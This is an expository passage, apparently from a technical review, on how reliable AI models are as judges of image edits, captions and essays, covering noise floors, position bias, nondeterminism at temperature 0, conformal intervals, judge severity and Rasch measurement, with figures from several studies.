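A cue is a fair test only if it leaves the quality of the edit unchanged. Three other model set-ups checked 110 images per cue for damage. The researchers also tested these validators on images in which they had blurred or partly undone the edit. Gemini 3.5 noticed more of these as the damage grew, while GPT-4o-mini noticed a blurred edit but rarely a partly undone one. People checked 30 images for each of the ten cues that alter the image. Only the magnified inset caused real doubt. The human checker found that it had changed the edit in 2 of 30 images on a strict criterion, or 11 of 30 counting slight changes. The researchers left the inset out of their overall counts.

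These checks are weakened by the fact that Gemini 3.5 was both a validator and one of the judges being tested, and that the human checkers knew what the study was looking for. A bigger problem is that the checks covered only whether the requested edit was still as well done as before. A judge of detail preservation might be right to deduct points for a sticker that nobody asked for. Instruction adherence is a cleaner test, because a sticker in the corner doesn't affect whether the edit removed a car as instructed.

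#### The noise floors

For each judge, the researchers measured two floors, or amounts by which ratings change when nothing relevant has changed. The re-query floor comes from sending 200 unaltered items again. The zero-dose floor comes from re-saving the image as a high-quality JPEG, a change that is practically invisible. The table gives the average size of the change in points, regardless of direction, with the range over the three axes. (The paper prints ten times these values, and it sets each floor slightly below the measured average to allow for sampling error.)

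| Judge | Re-query floor | Zero-dose floor | Change with sticker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.91–1.03 | 0.62–0.77 | 1.08–1.95 |
| Gemini 3.5 | 1.30–1.51 | 1.52–1.75 | 1.48–1.76 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.18–0.20 | 0.27–0.31 | 0.89–1.05 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.19–0.34 | 0.24–0.37 | 1.13–1.64 |
| VIEScore on GPT-4o | 0.29–0.38 | 0.37–0.49 | 0.81–1.08 |

A one-point change in a rating from Qwen 3.5 is several times the usual noise, but a one-point change from Gemini 3.5 is smaller than the amount its ratings typically move when the same request is sent twice.

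Huang and colleagues counted an effect as larger than noise only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval was above both floors. Without the inset, half of the judge-cue combinations passed for instruction adherence, 34 of 55 for editing quality, and 32 of 55 for detail preservation. The increased saturation cue never passed.

The noise floors are somewhat uncertain. Brightening the image changed Gemini's ratings by about 0.8 points on average, well below the 1.3 to 1.5 points from resending the same image. Changing the image should produce at least as much variation as resending it. The noise may have differed between batches of calls, or the 200 repeated items may have been harder to rate than the rest.

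The direction of the changes also matters because noise raises some ratings and lowers others, so it largely cancels in a signed average. The made-up praise raised the average rating for every judge on every axis, by 0.2 to 0.7 points. The sticker lowered instruction adherence by 0.6 to 1.0 points for all five judges. The size of the change in Gemini's ratings with a sticker was about the same as its zero-dose floor, but its average rating fell by 0.7 to 1.5 points, depending on the axis, which is a clear effect that the floor comparison alone would have missed.

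Shifts like these can alter a leaderboard if only some of the entrants carry the cue. When the researchers put the overlaid word on only one editing model's images, in a set with 17 editing models, first place went to a different model under all five judges. In another set, with eight models, none of the cues they tried changed the winner. Taking the median of the judges' standardised ratings didn't remove the problem, since the judges mostly erred in the same direction. The median still fell by 0.45 standard deviations with the sticker and rose by 0.16 with the made-up praise.

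### The order of the images

Presentation order had the largest effect on pairwise judgments. When Huang and colleagues swapped the two edits, Qwen 3.5 reversed 60.9% of its choices, compared with 10.5% when they sent the same request again. The five judges reversed between 1.0% and 10.5% of their choices on a repeated request. A sixth judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, reversed 45.5% of its choices after a swap but 1.2% on a repeated request, so repeating requests alone would have made it look almost perfectly consistent. Gemini 3.5 had the noisiest ratings of the five but was the most stable under swaps, keeping about 90% of its choices.

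A common remedy is to show the model each pair in both orders and keep only the pairs where it picks the same output both times. For Kimi K2.5, this kept 79% of the pairs and raised agreement with human preferences from 88% to 93% of the decided pairs. For Qwen 3.5, it kept 31%, and agreement fell from 50% to 37%. The rule discards choices that depend on the order, but the remaining ones can still be wrong.

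*When the Judge Acts* (Seo, 2026) tests how the order of candidate images affects which one a user receives. It used 300 prompts about scenes from ten countries, each with three or four generated images that people had already rated for fit with the prompt. A judge picked one image per prompt, and Seo repeated the choice with the images in three different orders. For a prompt asking for a Chilean family lunch with children finishing a corn pie, Qwen3-VL-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, picked whichever image came first. Depending on the order, the user would have received an image rated 0, 0.5 or 0.83 out of 1.

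Across all prompts, the 4B judge picked the first image in 48.8% of calls, where an even spread would give 27.8%. Reordering the images changed its choice on 59.7% of prompts. This wasn't sampling noise, because the software always chose the most probable token. Replacing the labels A, B, C and D with arbitrary codes didn't help. The images the judge chose had an average rating of 0.770, compared with 0.730 for a random pick, 0.799 for the image with the highest CLIP similarity to the prompt and 0.929 for the best image available.

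An 8B model from the same family picked the first image in 27.3% of calls, so it had almost no overall preference for that position, but its choice still changed with the order of the images on 43.0% of prompts. Its advantage over a random pick was 0.097, more than double the 4B judge's 0.039.

Averaging can reduce order effects, one kind of repeatable error, if the evaluator changes the order between calls, because a preference for the first position then helps a different image each time. The 4B judge would have made the same choice in three calls with the same order, but Seo raised its advantage over a random pick from 0.039 to 0.065 by taking the majority choice over three different orders.

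Accepting only unanimous choices worked well for the 4B judge. Its choices beat a random pick by 0.141 on the 40% of prompts that passed this filter, and did worse than a random pick on the rest. For the 8B judge, the filter mostly discarded good choices, since the rejected ones still beat a random pick by 0.068. An evaluator who replaces the judge therefore has to test the filter again.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't settle the matter

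Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At 0, it always chooses the most probable token, so identical requests should get identical replies. Lowering the temperature reduces noise. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a text judge scored the same 30 replies five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of a reply's five scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at 1.

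Some noise can remain even at temperature 0, however. Huang and colleagues requested temperature 0 from every judge that allowed it, including Gemini 3.5, which had the highest re-query floor. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains how this can happen. Computers round sums, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch can change the order of the additions. The token probabilities then shift very slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model writes, and the rest of the reply may then differ too.

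In the laboratory's own test, 1,000 identical requests at temperature 0 produced 80 different replies, according to lecture slides from UNC Charlotte. When the order of the additions was fixed, all 1,000 replies were the same. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how evaluators who run an open model themselves can get this behaviour from SGLang, a program for running language models. Users of commercial services have less control. Anthropic warns in its developer documentation that results at temperature 0 "will not be fully deterministic", and OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting.

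A deterministic judge can give the same score every time even when another score was almost as likely. If the probabilities are 0.51 for a 4 and 0.49 for a 3, the judge always writes 4, so repeating the request doesn't reveal how close the two scores were. Re-saving the file might still tip the score to 3. Changing the temperature also does little to reduce inconsistencies that have other causes. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), a measure of a small Qwen model's instability in choosing between two texts stayed at 0.38 on hard examples at every temperature from 0.1 to 0.9.

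### Measuring the noise floor

Before interpreting a difference between scores, an evaluator needs to know how much the judge's scores differ when it rates the same output twice. To measure this, the evaluator can send the requests for a few hundred of the outputs twice, with the settings of the real run, and record the difference $d$ between the two scores on each axis. The noise variance is half the average of $d^2$. Gemini's odd result with brightness is a good reason to mix the repeat calls in with the main run instead of making them on another day. Measuring each generator separately is also useful, because a judge's scores may vary more for some kinds of image than for others.

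What counts as a small difference depends on the comparison. With a noise variance of 0.5, the gap between single scores for two equally good images has a standard deviation of one point, so a one-point gap between two images means very little. For two generators with 1,000 images each and one call per image, the noise in the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5}{1000}} \approx 0.03$$

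Re-query noise is then far too small to explain a lead of 0.2 points, but it could explain a lead of 0.05. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for text models in public administration, the judge scored 200 answers per task ten times. The noise in its scores was about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models in the ranking, so the researchers advise reading the ranking as broad tiers.

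Re-query noise is also only part of the uncertainty in an average, because a different set of prompts would have given a different result. Suppose each generator is allowed 150 calls, and the variances are again 1.0 between images and 0.5 between calls. Scoring 50 images three times each gives an average with a standard error of 0.15, while scoring 150 images once each gives 0.10. It is therefore better to score new images when comparing generators, although repeat calls are more useful for filtering.

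Evaluators can use the same sample to test whether harmless changes affect the scores, such as re-saving the file, swapping the order or rewording the instructions. These effects matter most when the generators' own outputs differ in the same way. If one generator tends to leave watermarks in its pictures and its rival doesn't, the results from Huang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 would rate the watermarked pictures 0.2 to 0.4 points lower for the watermark alone, while Kimi K2.5's scores would hardly change. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, a 0.3-point lead for the rival could therefore come entirely from the watermark, however many times the evaluator repeats the calls.

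## Why a judge can rank well and still score badly

Judge P, from the earlier five-image example, put every image in the right order with scores that were all two points too high. A judge can also get most of its scores exactly right and the order wrong, like the new Judge R here:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Average error | Exact matches | Spearman with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
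| Human raters | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | | | |
| Judge P | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 2.0 | 0 of 5 | 1.00 |
| Judge R | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1.2 | 3 of 5 | 0.45 |

The average error is the mean absolute difference between the judge's score and the human score. Judge R matches the human score on three images, but it gives both the best and the worst image a 5. P is clearly better for picking a winner. Neither works for a filter that keeps images scoring at least 7, because P wrongly keeps C and D along with E, and R rejects all five.

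An evaluator with a few human scores could easily correct P's error by spotting the constant gap and subtracting two from each of P's scores, but the errors of real judges are less regular.

### Three judges and 5,717 answers

The 2024 MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark by Chen and colleagues covers 14 kinds of task, such as describing photographs, reading charts and solving mathematics problems. Six of the researchers scored models' answers from 1 to 5, with one researcher scoring each answer. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) had three newer judges score 5,717 of these answers: LLaVA-Critic-7B, a small open model that specialises in judging; Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, an open general-purpose model; and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model.

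The last column below shows the result of giving every answer a 4, the most common human score. It comes from the counts of human scores, not from a judge.

| | LLaVA-Critic | Phi-4 | Gemini | Always 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 32.2% | 34.2% | 32.1% | 31.3% |
| Within one point | 75.1% | 76.1% | 70.3% | 76.4% |
| Average error | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.03 |
| Pearson with humans | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.46 | none |

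On the first three measures, the judges do hardly better than a program that never looks at the answer. But the correlations show that they do tend to give better answers higher scores. Gemini has the highest correlation and the largest average error, while Phi-4 has the lowest correlation and the smallest error. The choice between them depends on whether the scores will be used to rank answers or to decide which ones are good enough.

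The judges also reached similar agreement rates in different ways. Phi-4 gave a 4 to 57% of the answers that people had scored 5, but also to 34% of those that people had scored 1. Gemini tended to score at the ends of the scale. It gave a 5 to 52% of the answers that people had scored 4, and a 1 to 10% of them.

Kumar and colleagues also calculated the average difference between judge and human at each human score:

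| Human score | Answers | LLaVA-Critic | Phi-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 641 | +1.73 | +1.98 | +0.89 |
| 2 | 707 | +1.21 | +1.13 | +0.43 |
| 3 | 1,263 | +0.79 | +0.34 | +0.23 |
| 4 | 1,791 | +0.10 | −0.35 | −0.15 |
| 5 | 1,314 | −0.74 | −1.04 | −0.87 |
| All | | +0.38 | +0.08 | −0.05 |

Gemini's overall difference from the human scores is almost zero because its generous scores for bad answers cancel its harsh scores for good ones. Severity, a judge's steady tendency to score high or low, therefore can't fully describe these errors. Some of the pattern would appear with any imperfect judge, because a judge can't score below a human 1 or above a human 5. Mistakes by the human raters add to the effect, since some answers they scored 1 deserved better.

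### Turning a score into an interval

With errors this large, a 4 from one of these judges is hard to interpret. Kumar and colleagues calculated how wide a range of scores a judge would need to include the human score 90% of the time. They used **conformal prediction**, which sets the range from errors on outputs that people have already scored.

In the simplest form of conformal prediction, the evaluator trains a small program to predict the human score from the judge's output. The evaluator then tests it on a separate set of, say, 99 answers with known human scores and sorts the 99 errors by size. If the 90th smallest error is 1.5 points, every new prediction gets a margin of 1.5 points on each side, so a prediction of 3.2 becomes an interval from 1.7 to 4.7.

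The 90% comes from counting. If a new answer comes from the same source as the 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the original errors. For $n$ scored answers and a permitted miss rate of $\alpha$, the margin is the error at position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. This works even if the errors are lopsided or the judge is poor, though a poor judge gets wide intervals. It can fail if the new answers differ from the scored ones, for example because they come from a new generator.

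Kumar and colleagues used the probabilities that the judge assigned to the digits 1 to 5, not just the digit it wrote. In their main version, a small neural network turns these probabilities into an estimated distribution of human scores. The interval covers the most probable part of that distribution, so its width varies from answer to answer. They calibrated the method on half the answers, tested it on the other half, and repeated this with ten random splits.

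The average interval was 3.05 points wide for LLaVA-Critic, 3.13 for Phi-4 and 2.85 for Gemini. The scale spans only 4 points, from 1 to 5, so these intervals barely narrow down the score. An interval from 1.6 to 4.65, for instance, rules out only a 1 and a 5. About 89% of the human scores are between 2 and 5, so an evaluator could nearly reach the target coverage without a judge by assigning the 3-point interval from 2 to 5 to every answer.

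The 90% is also an average over all answers, and the intervals miss most often on the worst ones, which a filter for bad outputs would need to catch. For answers with a human score of 1, LLaVA-Critic's intervals included that score only 53% of the time. Extending the intervals to whole numbers raised this to 89%, but the average width over all answers grew to 3.60.

### Aesthetics, infographics and captions

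Interval widths varied a lot between tasks. For LLaVA-Critic they ranged from 2.08 points (52% of the range) on questions about image aesthetics to 3.50 (88%) on infographics. (The paper's abstract gives lower percentages because it divides by the five score levels instead of the four points between 1 and 5.) The order of tasks by width was broadly similar for the other two judges, so it makes sense to calibrate tasks separately. When Kumar and colleagues calibrated groups of easy, medium and hard tasks separately, the whole-number intervals for the easy group shrank from 3.55 to 2.96 points, and those for the hard group grew from 3.63 to 3.78.

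A high correlation didn't guarantee narrow intervals. LLaVA-Critic had its highest correlation, 0.51, on questions about charts, where its intervals were 3.08 points wide. On WIT, a set of Wikipedia images, its correlation was only 0.16, but its intervals were narrower, at 2.38 points. Kumar and colleagues call this "ranking-scoring decoupling" and interpret the chart result as a case where the judge ranks well but can't assign reliable scores.

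"Ranks well" overstates a correlation of 0.51. The width of an interval also depends on how much the human scores vary. If people gave nearly every answer a 3 or a 4, the intervals could be narrow even for a judge that couldn't distinguish better answers from worse ones. That could explain the WIT result.

The sharpest contrast comes from Polaris, a set of 8,726 image captions, each with an average score from several people. With the same judge and the same method, the results were very different:

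| LLaVA-Critic on | 14 tasks, one rater | Captions, several raters |
|---|---|---|
| Average interval width | 3.05 | 0.68 |
| Pearson with humans | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| Exact agreement | 32% | 81% |

Kumar and colleagues attribute the narrower intervals to a clearer task and better human labels. The second explanation matters for every comparison between judges and people, because noise in the human scores looks like judge error. If $R$ is the reliability of the human scores and the noise is random, then

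$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R}$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the judge's correlation with noise-free human scores. Suppose one rater's scores have a reliability of 0.5. Even a perfect judge would then have a correlation of only 0.71 with them, and an observed 0.40 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.57. Averaging three such raters would raise the reliability to 0.75 and the perfect judge's correlation to 0.87.

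Label noise is unlikely to explain the whole difference, though. If the caption scores were free of noise, the single-rater scores would need a reliability of about 0.2 to lower the correlation from 0.91 to 0.40, meaning that four fifths of their variance was noise. Nobody can calculate their actual reliability from these data, because each answer has only one score, but 0.2 would be low for raters who were trying to be careful.

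The two sets also differ in how their scores are spread. LLaVA-Critic's agreement rates at each level imply that at least 47% of the captions have the lowest human score, compared with 11% of the answers in the other set. The judge gave a 1 to 99.6% of these captions, but gave a 5 to only 28% of the captions that people had scored 5. A large group of obvious failures makes both the correlation and the intervals look better.

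The choice of judge also mattered. Phi-4 scored 924 of the captions, but its scores had a correlation of 0.13 with the human scores, and its intervals were 3.60 points wide. So a simple task and averaged labels were not enough to produce narrow intervals. Separating the explanations would require changing one factor at a time, for example by recalibrating LLaVA-Critic on the same captions with one person's score instead of the average.

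### Agreement on each axis

With several human raters per image, researchers can measure how well people agree with each other and hold the judge to the same standard. *ImagenWorld* (Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues, 2026) did this with images from 14 generators. Three people scored each image from 1 to 5 on four axes, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the same axes using the VIEScore approach. The researchers compared each person with the average of the other two, and the judge with pairs of raters in the same way. The last column gives the judge's average difference from the human scores, after rescaling to 0–1.

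| Axis | Spearman, person with people | Spearman, judge with people | Judge minus people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt relevance | 0.67 | 0.70 | −0.07 |
| Aesthetic quality | 0.55 | 0.62 | −0.01 |
| Content coherence | 0.50 | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Absence of artifacts | 0.64 | 0.59 | +0.06 |

The judge tracked the other raters at least as well as a person did on three axes. Artifacts were the exception, and the only axis on which the judge was too generous, by about a quarter of a point on the original five-point scale. According to Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues, it was too lenient about flaws such as unreadable text and misaligned layouts. The judge's correlation was slightly lower for content coherence than for artifacts, but people agreed with each other even less on content coherence.

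The judge's agreement with people also varied by generator. For images made from a text prompt alone, the correlation was 0.81 for Infinity and only 0.39 for GPT-Image-1. Almost all of GPT-Image-1's images got high human scores, with a standard deviation of 0.10 compared with Infinity's 0.24, so there were few real differences to detect. The human raters also agreed less with each other on GPT-Image-1's images. The low correlation therefore doesn't mean the judge was particularly bad at rating them.

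The judge's scores, averaged over many images, ranked the generators mostly correctly. Across the ten generators that worked from text alone, the judge's averages and the human averages had a Spearman correlation of 0.92. The biggest disagreement was over UNO, which ranked fifth by the human averages and eighth by the judge's.

On the hardest task, editing a picture with the help of several reference images, the judge put all four generators in the same order as people did but scored every one of them lower:

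| Generator | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| OmniGen2 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| BAGEL | 0.43 | 0.38 |

A company that required an average of 0.6 would accept Gemini 2.0 Flash based on the human scores but reject it based on the judge's. Adding a constant to the judge's scores wouldn't fully correct them, since the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores ranges from 0.04 to 0.11.

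### What agreement between judges can show

*Whose Values Are Generated?* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that checking one judge against another, which is cheaper than collecting human scores, can be misleading. The study examined the cultural values that generated images express, such as whether a classroom scene suggests hierarchy or equality. For 60 pairs of images, three people and three judges decided which image expressed a given value more strongly, with "about the same" as a third option. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and its choice counted only if it was the same both times.

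| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with judge | 74% | 0.55 |
| Person with person | 54% | 0.30 |
| Best judge with human majority | 50% | 0.30 |
| Majority of judges with human majority | 38% | 0.15 |

The judges agreed with each other far more than with people. Most of the gap came from ties. The human majority answered "about the same" for 30 of the 60 pairs, but the majority of judges did so for only five. When the human majority did choose an image, the judges' majority chose the same one in 22 of 30 cases. The judges were therefore reasonably good at identifying the stronger image but reported a difference where people usually saw none. An evaluator who looked only at agreement between judges would have missed this.

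The reason is that judges can share errors. Suppose a judge's score is the sum of the output's real quality, an error that other judges also make and an error of its own, all unrelated to each other. If their variances are $q$, $s$ and $e$, two such judges have a correlation of

$$r_{\text{judges}} = \frac{q+s}{q+s+e}$$

and each has a correlation with real quality of

$$r_{\text{quality}} = \sqrt{\frac{q}{q+s+e}}$$

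Here are two invented cases:

| | $q$ | $s$ | $e$ | Judge with judge | Judge with quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared error | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Large shared error | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

The two pairs of judges agree equally well, but one pair is much more accurate. Shared errors are a concern for image judges. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues described above, a sticker or a made-up favourable review moved five judges' scores mostly in the same direction.

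Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement. Under the same assumptions, if two judges' scores correlate at 0.3, each judge's correlation with real quality is at most $\sqrt{0.3} \approx 0.55$. An evaluator can therefore use a second judge to find outputs whose scores need checking, but not to confirm the scores on which both judges agree.

Combining judges doesn't always help either. Kumar and colleagues got intervals with an average width of 3.14 when they used the score probabilities of all three of their judges, and 2.85 when they used Gemini's alone. They think the weaker judges added more noise than information, given the number of human scores available for calibration.

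### When people don't agree either

Comparing a judge's scores with people's is useful only if the people's scores are meaningful. *ManimAgent* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns sections of scientific papers into short animations. A GPT-5.5 judge looks at four frames from each rendered scene and gives scores from 0 to 100 for logical flow, layout and accuracy. The system stops revising a scene once its average score reaches 90.

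On 37 videos, the judge's scores had a Pearson correlation of −0.17 and a Spearman correlation of −0.20 with human ratings of quality. Its pass or fail decisions matched people's 49% of the time, with a kappa of −0.07. With so few videos, the 95% confidence interval for the Pearson correlation runs from about −0.47 to 0.16, so these results don't show that the judge generally scored worse videos higher. There may have been no relationship or even a weak positive one.

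The human raters had the same problem. Asked whether a video was usable without major repair, they agreed no better than chance, with a kappa of −0.01. On the five scored qualities, their intraclass correlations were between −0.09 and 0.33. Even an excellent judge would have had trouble matching such scores. The judge also saw still frames, while the people watched the videos and used a different rubric. The result is therefore weak evidence of how good the judge was, but it leaves the system's cut-off of 90 without support. Jiang and colleagues use the judge's scores only inside the system and base their main results on the human ratings, although the lack of agreement between raters weakens those results too.

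A judge can agree poorly with people because the judge is bad, the human raters are noisy, or people understand the rubric differently. Having at least two people score some of the same outputs is the simplest way to find out whether the human scores are part of the problem.

### When to compare outputs directly

If an evaluator only needs to know which output is better, pairwise judging avoids some of the problems with scoring. The judge doesn't have to distinguish a 3 from a 4, and it can rank two outputs that would both have received a 4. In the 2024 benchmark, Chen and colleagues found that an early Gemini model gave most answers about 4 points and seldom a 1 or 2. The model was much more consistent on pairs. Over six repeats, it gave the same reply more than half the time for 55% of the pairs but only 5% of the scored answers. For GPT-4V, the figures were 68% of the pairs and 61% of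 the scored answers.

It is harder to tell how much more accurate pairwise judging was, because a correlation can't be compared with a percentage. GPT-4V's scores had an average correlation of 0.49 with human scores, and it chose the same answer as people in 77% of pairs without ties. When Chen and colleagues showed people GPT-4V's judgments, the people agreed with 79% of its pairwise choices and 70% of its scores. Part of that gap may exist because a pairwise choice has three possible answers and a score has five. People agreed with only 62% of GPT-4V's rankings of several answers, so the advantage didn't extend to every kind of comparison.

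Kumar and colleagues recommend pairwise judging wherever the intervals around scores are wide, but they didn't test it, and it won't fix every cause of wide intervals. If the human scores are noisy because people can't tell the outputs apart, a choice between those outputs may be unreliable too. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, the judges compared images directly and still named a winner in most of the pairs that people considered equal.

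Pairwise judging is most useful for choosing among a few outputs when people can see a difference but the judge's scores are often tied. The evaluator should show each pair in both orders, allow ties, and check on a sample whether the judge calls ties about as often as people do. Filtering outputs still requires scores, and the evaluator should compare some of them with human scores before relying on them.

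## Severity, compressed ranges and halo

An evaluator who needs scores, and not just choices between outputs, has to correct the judge's errors, and the right correction depends on the kind of error. A simple model separates the kinds. Suppose output $i$ has quality $q_i$, measured on the human raters' scale, and the average quality of all the outputs is $m$. The score that judge $j$ gives on call $t$ is then

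$$x_{ijt} = m + b_j (q_i - m) + s_j + g_{ij} + e_{ijt}$$

Take an image with a quality of 8, from a set with an average of 5:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $m$ | Average quality of the outputs | 5 |
| $b_j (q_i - m)$ | Distance from the average, stretched or squeezed by the judge | 0.5 × 3 = +1.5 |
| $s_j$ | Severity: the judge's steady shift up or down | −1 |
| $g_{ij}$ | Interaction: this judge's steady reaction to this output | +0.8 |
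| $e_{ijt}$ | Re-query noise | −0.3 |
| $x_{ijt}$ | Score | 6.0 |

A judge with a negative $s_j$ is severe and one with a positive $s_j$ is lenient. Judge P, whose scores were all two points too high, has $s_j = 2$ and $b_j = 1$. **Range compression** means $b_j$ is below 1. Without interaction or noise, the judge in the table gives 5.5 to an image of quality 8 and 2.5 to one of quality 2, so a real gap of six points shrinks to three. The interaction term covers preferences that repeat on every call, such as a preference for warm light. Self-preference, discussed later, is also an interaction.

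A compressed judge's severity depends on the quality of the images it scores. The judge in the table scores this set one point too low on average. On a set with an average quality of 7, its scores would average two points too low, and on a set with an average of 2, they would average half a point too high. An evaluator who measures severity on one set and subtracts it from scores on another can therefore make those scores less accurate.

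### Many-facet Rasch measurement

The additive model treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, and it can predict an impossible score such as 11 out of 10. Many-facet Rasch measurement, a method from educational testing that dates from 1989, avoids both problems by modelling the probability of each score. Its basic formula compares the probabilities of two neighbouring scores, $k$ and $k-1$:

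$$\log \frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k$$

$\theta$ is the output's quality, $\delta$ is the difficulty of getting high scores on this axis, $\alpha$ is the judge's severity, and $\tau_k$ is the difficulty of the step up to score $k$. A higher $\alpha$ means a stricter judge, so $\alpha$ has a minus sign. The "facets" are the things that affect the score, such as the output, the axis and the judge.

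Say an output has a quality of 2, the axis a difficulty of 0.5, the judge a severity of 1 and the step a difficulty of 0. The right-hand side is 0.5, so the odds of the higher score over the lower one are $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ to 1. If the judge gives one of these two scores, it gives the higher one 62% of the time. A judge with a severity of 0 would do so 82% of the time.

A program estimates all these quantities together from the scores. This is useful when each rater has scored only some of the outputs, because a low average could mean a strict rater or a batch of poor outputs. The program can distinguish the two as long as the raters' batches overlap.

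The basic formula has no equivalent of $b_j$ or $g_{ij}$. It assumes that all judges separate good outputs from bad ones equally sharply and that each judge is equally severe on every output. Compression and interactions violate these assumptions and appear as scores that fit the model badly. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that constant severity may be unrealistic, both across the things a rater scores and over a rating session. Unused scores are also a problem because a judge who only ever answers 3, 4 or 5 provides no data for the steps below 3, as Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) explain for a related model in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*.

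Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used the method on nine language models that rated social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness. They fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at values estimated from human ratings, which put the models on the human scale. All nine models rated comments as hateful more readily than the median human rater. But when they added a term for each combination of model and question, 30 of the 90 combinations differed significantly from what the model's overall severity predicted. The models were especially ready to label a comment hate speech but generally reluctant to rate it as dehumanising people or calling for violence or genocide, and a single severity figure for each model would not have shown these opposite errors.

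They also found that the steps between the five answers to the violence question were out of order, so at least one answer was never the most likely for any comment. The models still agreed well with each other on that question. Judges can therefore agree closely without using every level of a scale sensibly.

### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

The most thorough study of severity, *LLM Judges as Raters*, concerns text. This August 2026 audit, cited above for its repeatability results, fixed its hypotheses and main analyses before collecting any data. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which has five scoring axes and totals from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of the models also scored 1,400 English essays from the ASAP collection. Each model scored each essay three times.

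Here are six of the 12 judges on the Portuguese essays:

| Judge | Average difference from human scores | Pearson with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The average scores of the most lenient and most severe judges differed by 219 points, more than a fifth of the scale, but all 12 correlations with human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56. The correlations therefore gave little reason to prefer one judge over another and did not reveal how much the choice could change the average score.

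The human scores came from essay-correction websites, and nobody recorded who gave them, so the zero point is uncertain, but the distances between the judges don't depend on it. On the English essays, two trained raters differed by about 1% of the score range on average, while the judges spanned 15% to 33% of it. Eleven judges would span a wider range than two raters would, so standard deviations give a fairer comparison. The judges' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times that of the trained raters.

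Because every judge scored every Portuguese essay, the audit could split the variance of the scores into parts that correspond closely to the additive model:

| Source of variance | Share | Term in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Essays and their set topics | 60.2% | Quality, as the judges see it |
| Judges | 16.7% | Severity |
| Judges' reactions to particular essays and topics | 15.3% | Interaction |
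| Repeat calls | 7.8% | Noise |

The first row includes any errors that all the judges share. The third row also includes differences in stretch, because this calculation has no separate term for them. Averaging repeat calls reduces only the last row, which is the smallest.

Severity also depended on the wording and structure of the rubric. When the audit used a paraphrased rubric, the judges kept nearly the same order of severity in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but not in English (0.56). Asking for one overall score instead of five axis scores raised some judges' scores and lowered others', by as much as 0.8 standard deviations of the human scores.

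Range compression was harder to establish. The judges scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points above the human scores on average, and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Errors in the human scores would produce some of this pattern even if the judges did not compress the range, and the same problem affects the results from Kumar and colleagues.

The English essays had two independent human scores, so the audit grouped them by the first rater's score and compared the judges' scores with the second rater's. All 11 judges still showed compression in two of the four essay sets. It was absent in the third set and mostly reversed in the fourth, which consisted of long narratives. Evaluators therefore have to test for compression on the task at hand.

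#### New versions

The audit compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average score changed by more than chance would explain in all five:

| Change of version | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much more severe with the next, so the direction of a past change doesn't predict the next one. Agreement with human scores also clearly changed in four of the five pairs, contrary to the audit's prediction that severity could change while agreement stayed the same. All the models ran on one hosting platform, so differences in the serving software may have contributed to these changes.

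#### The remedies

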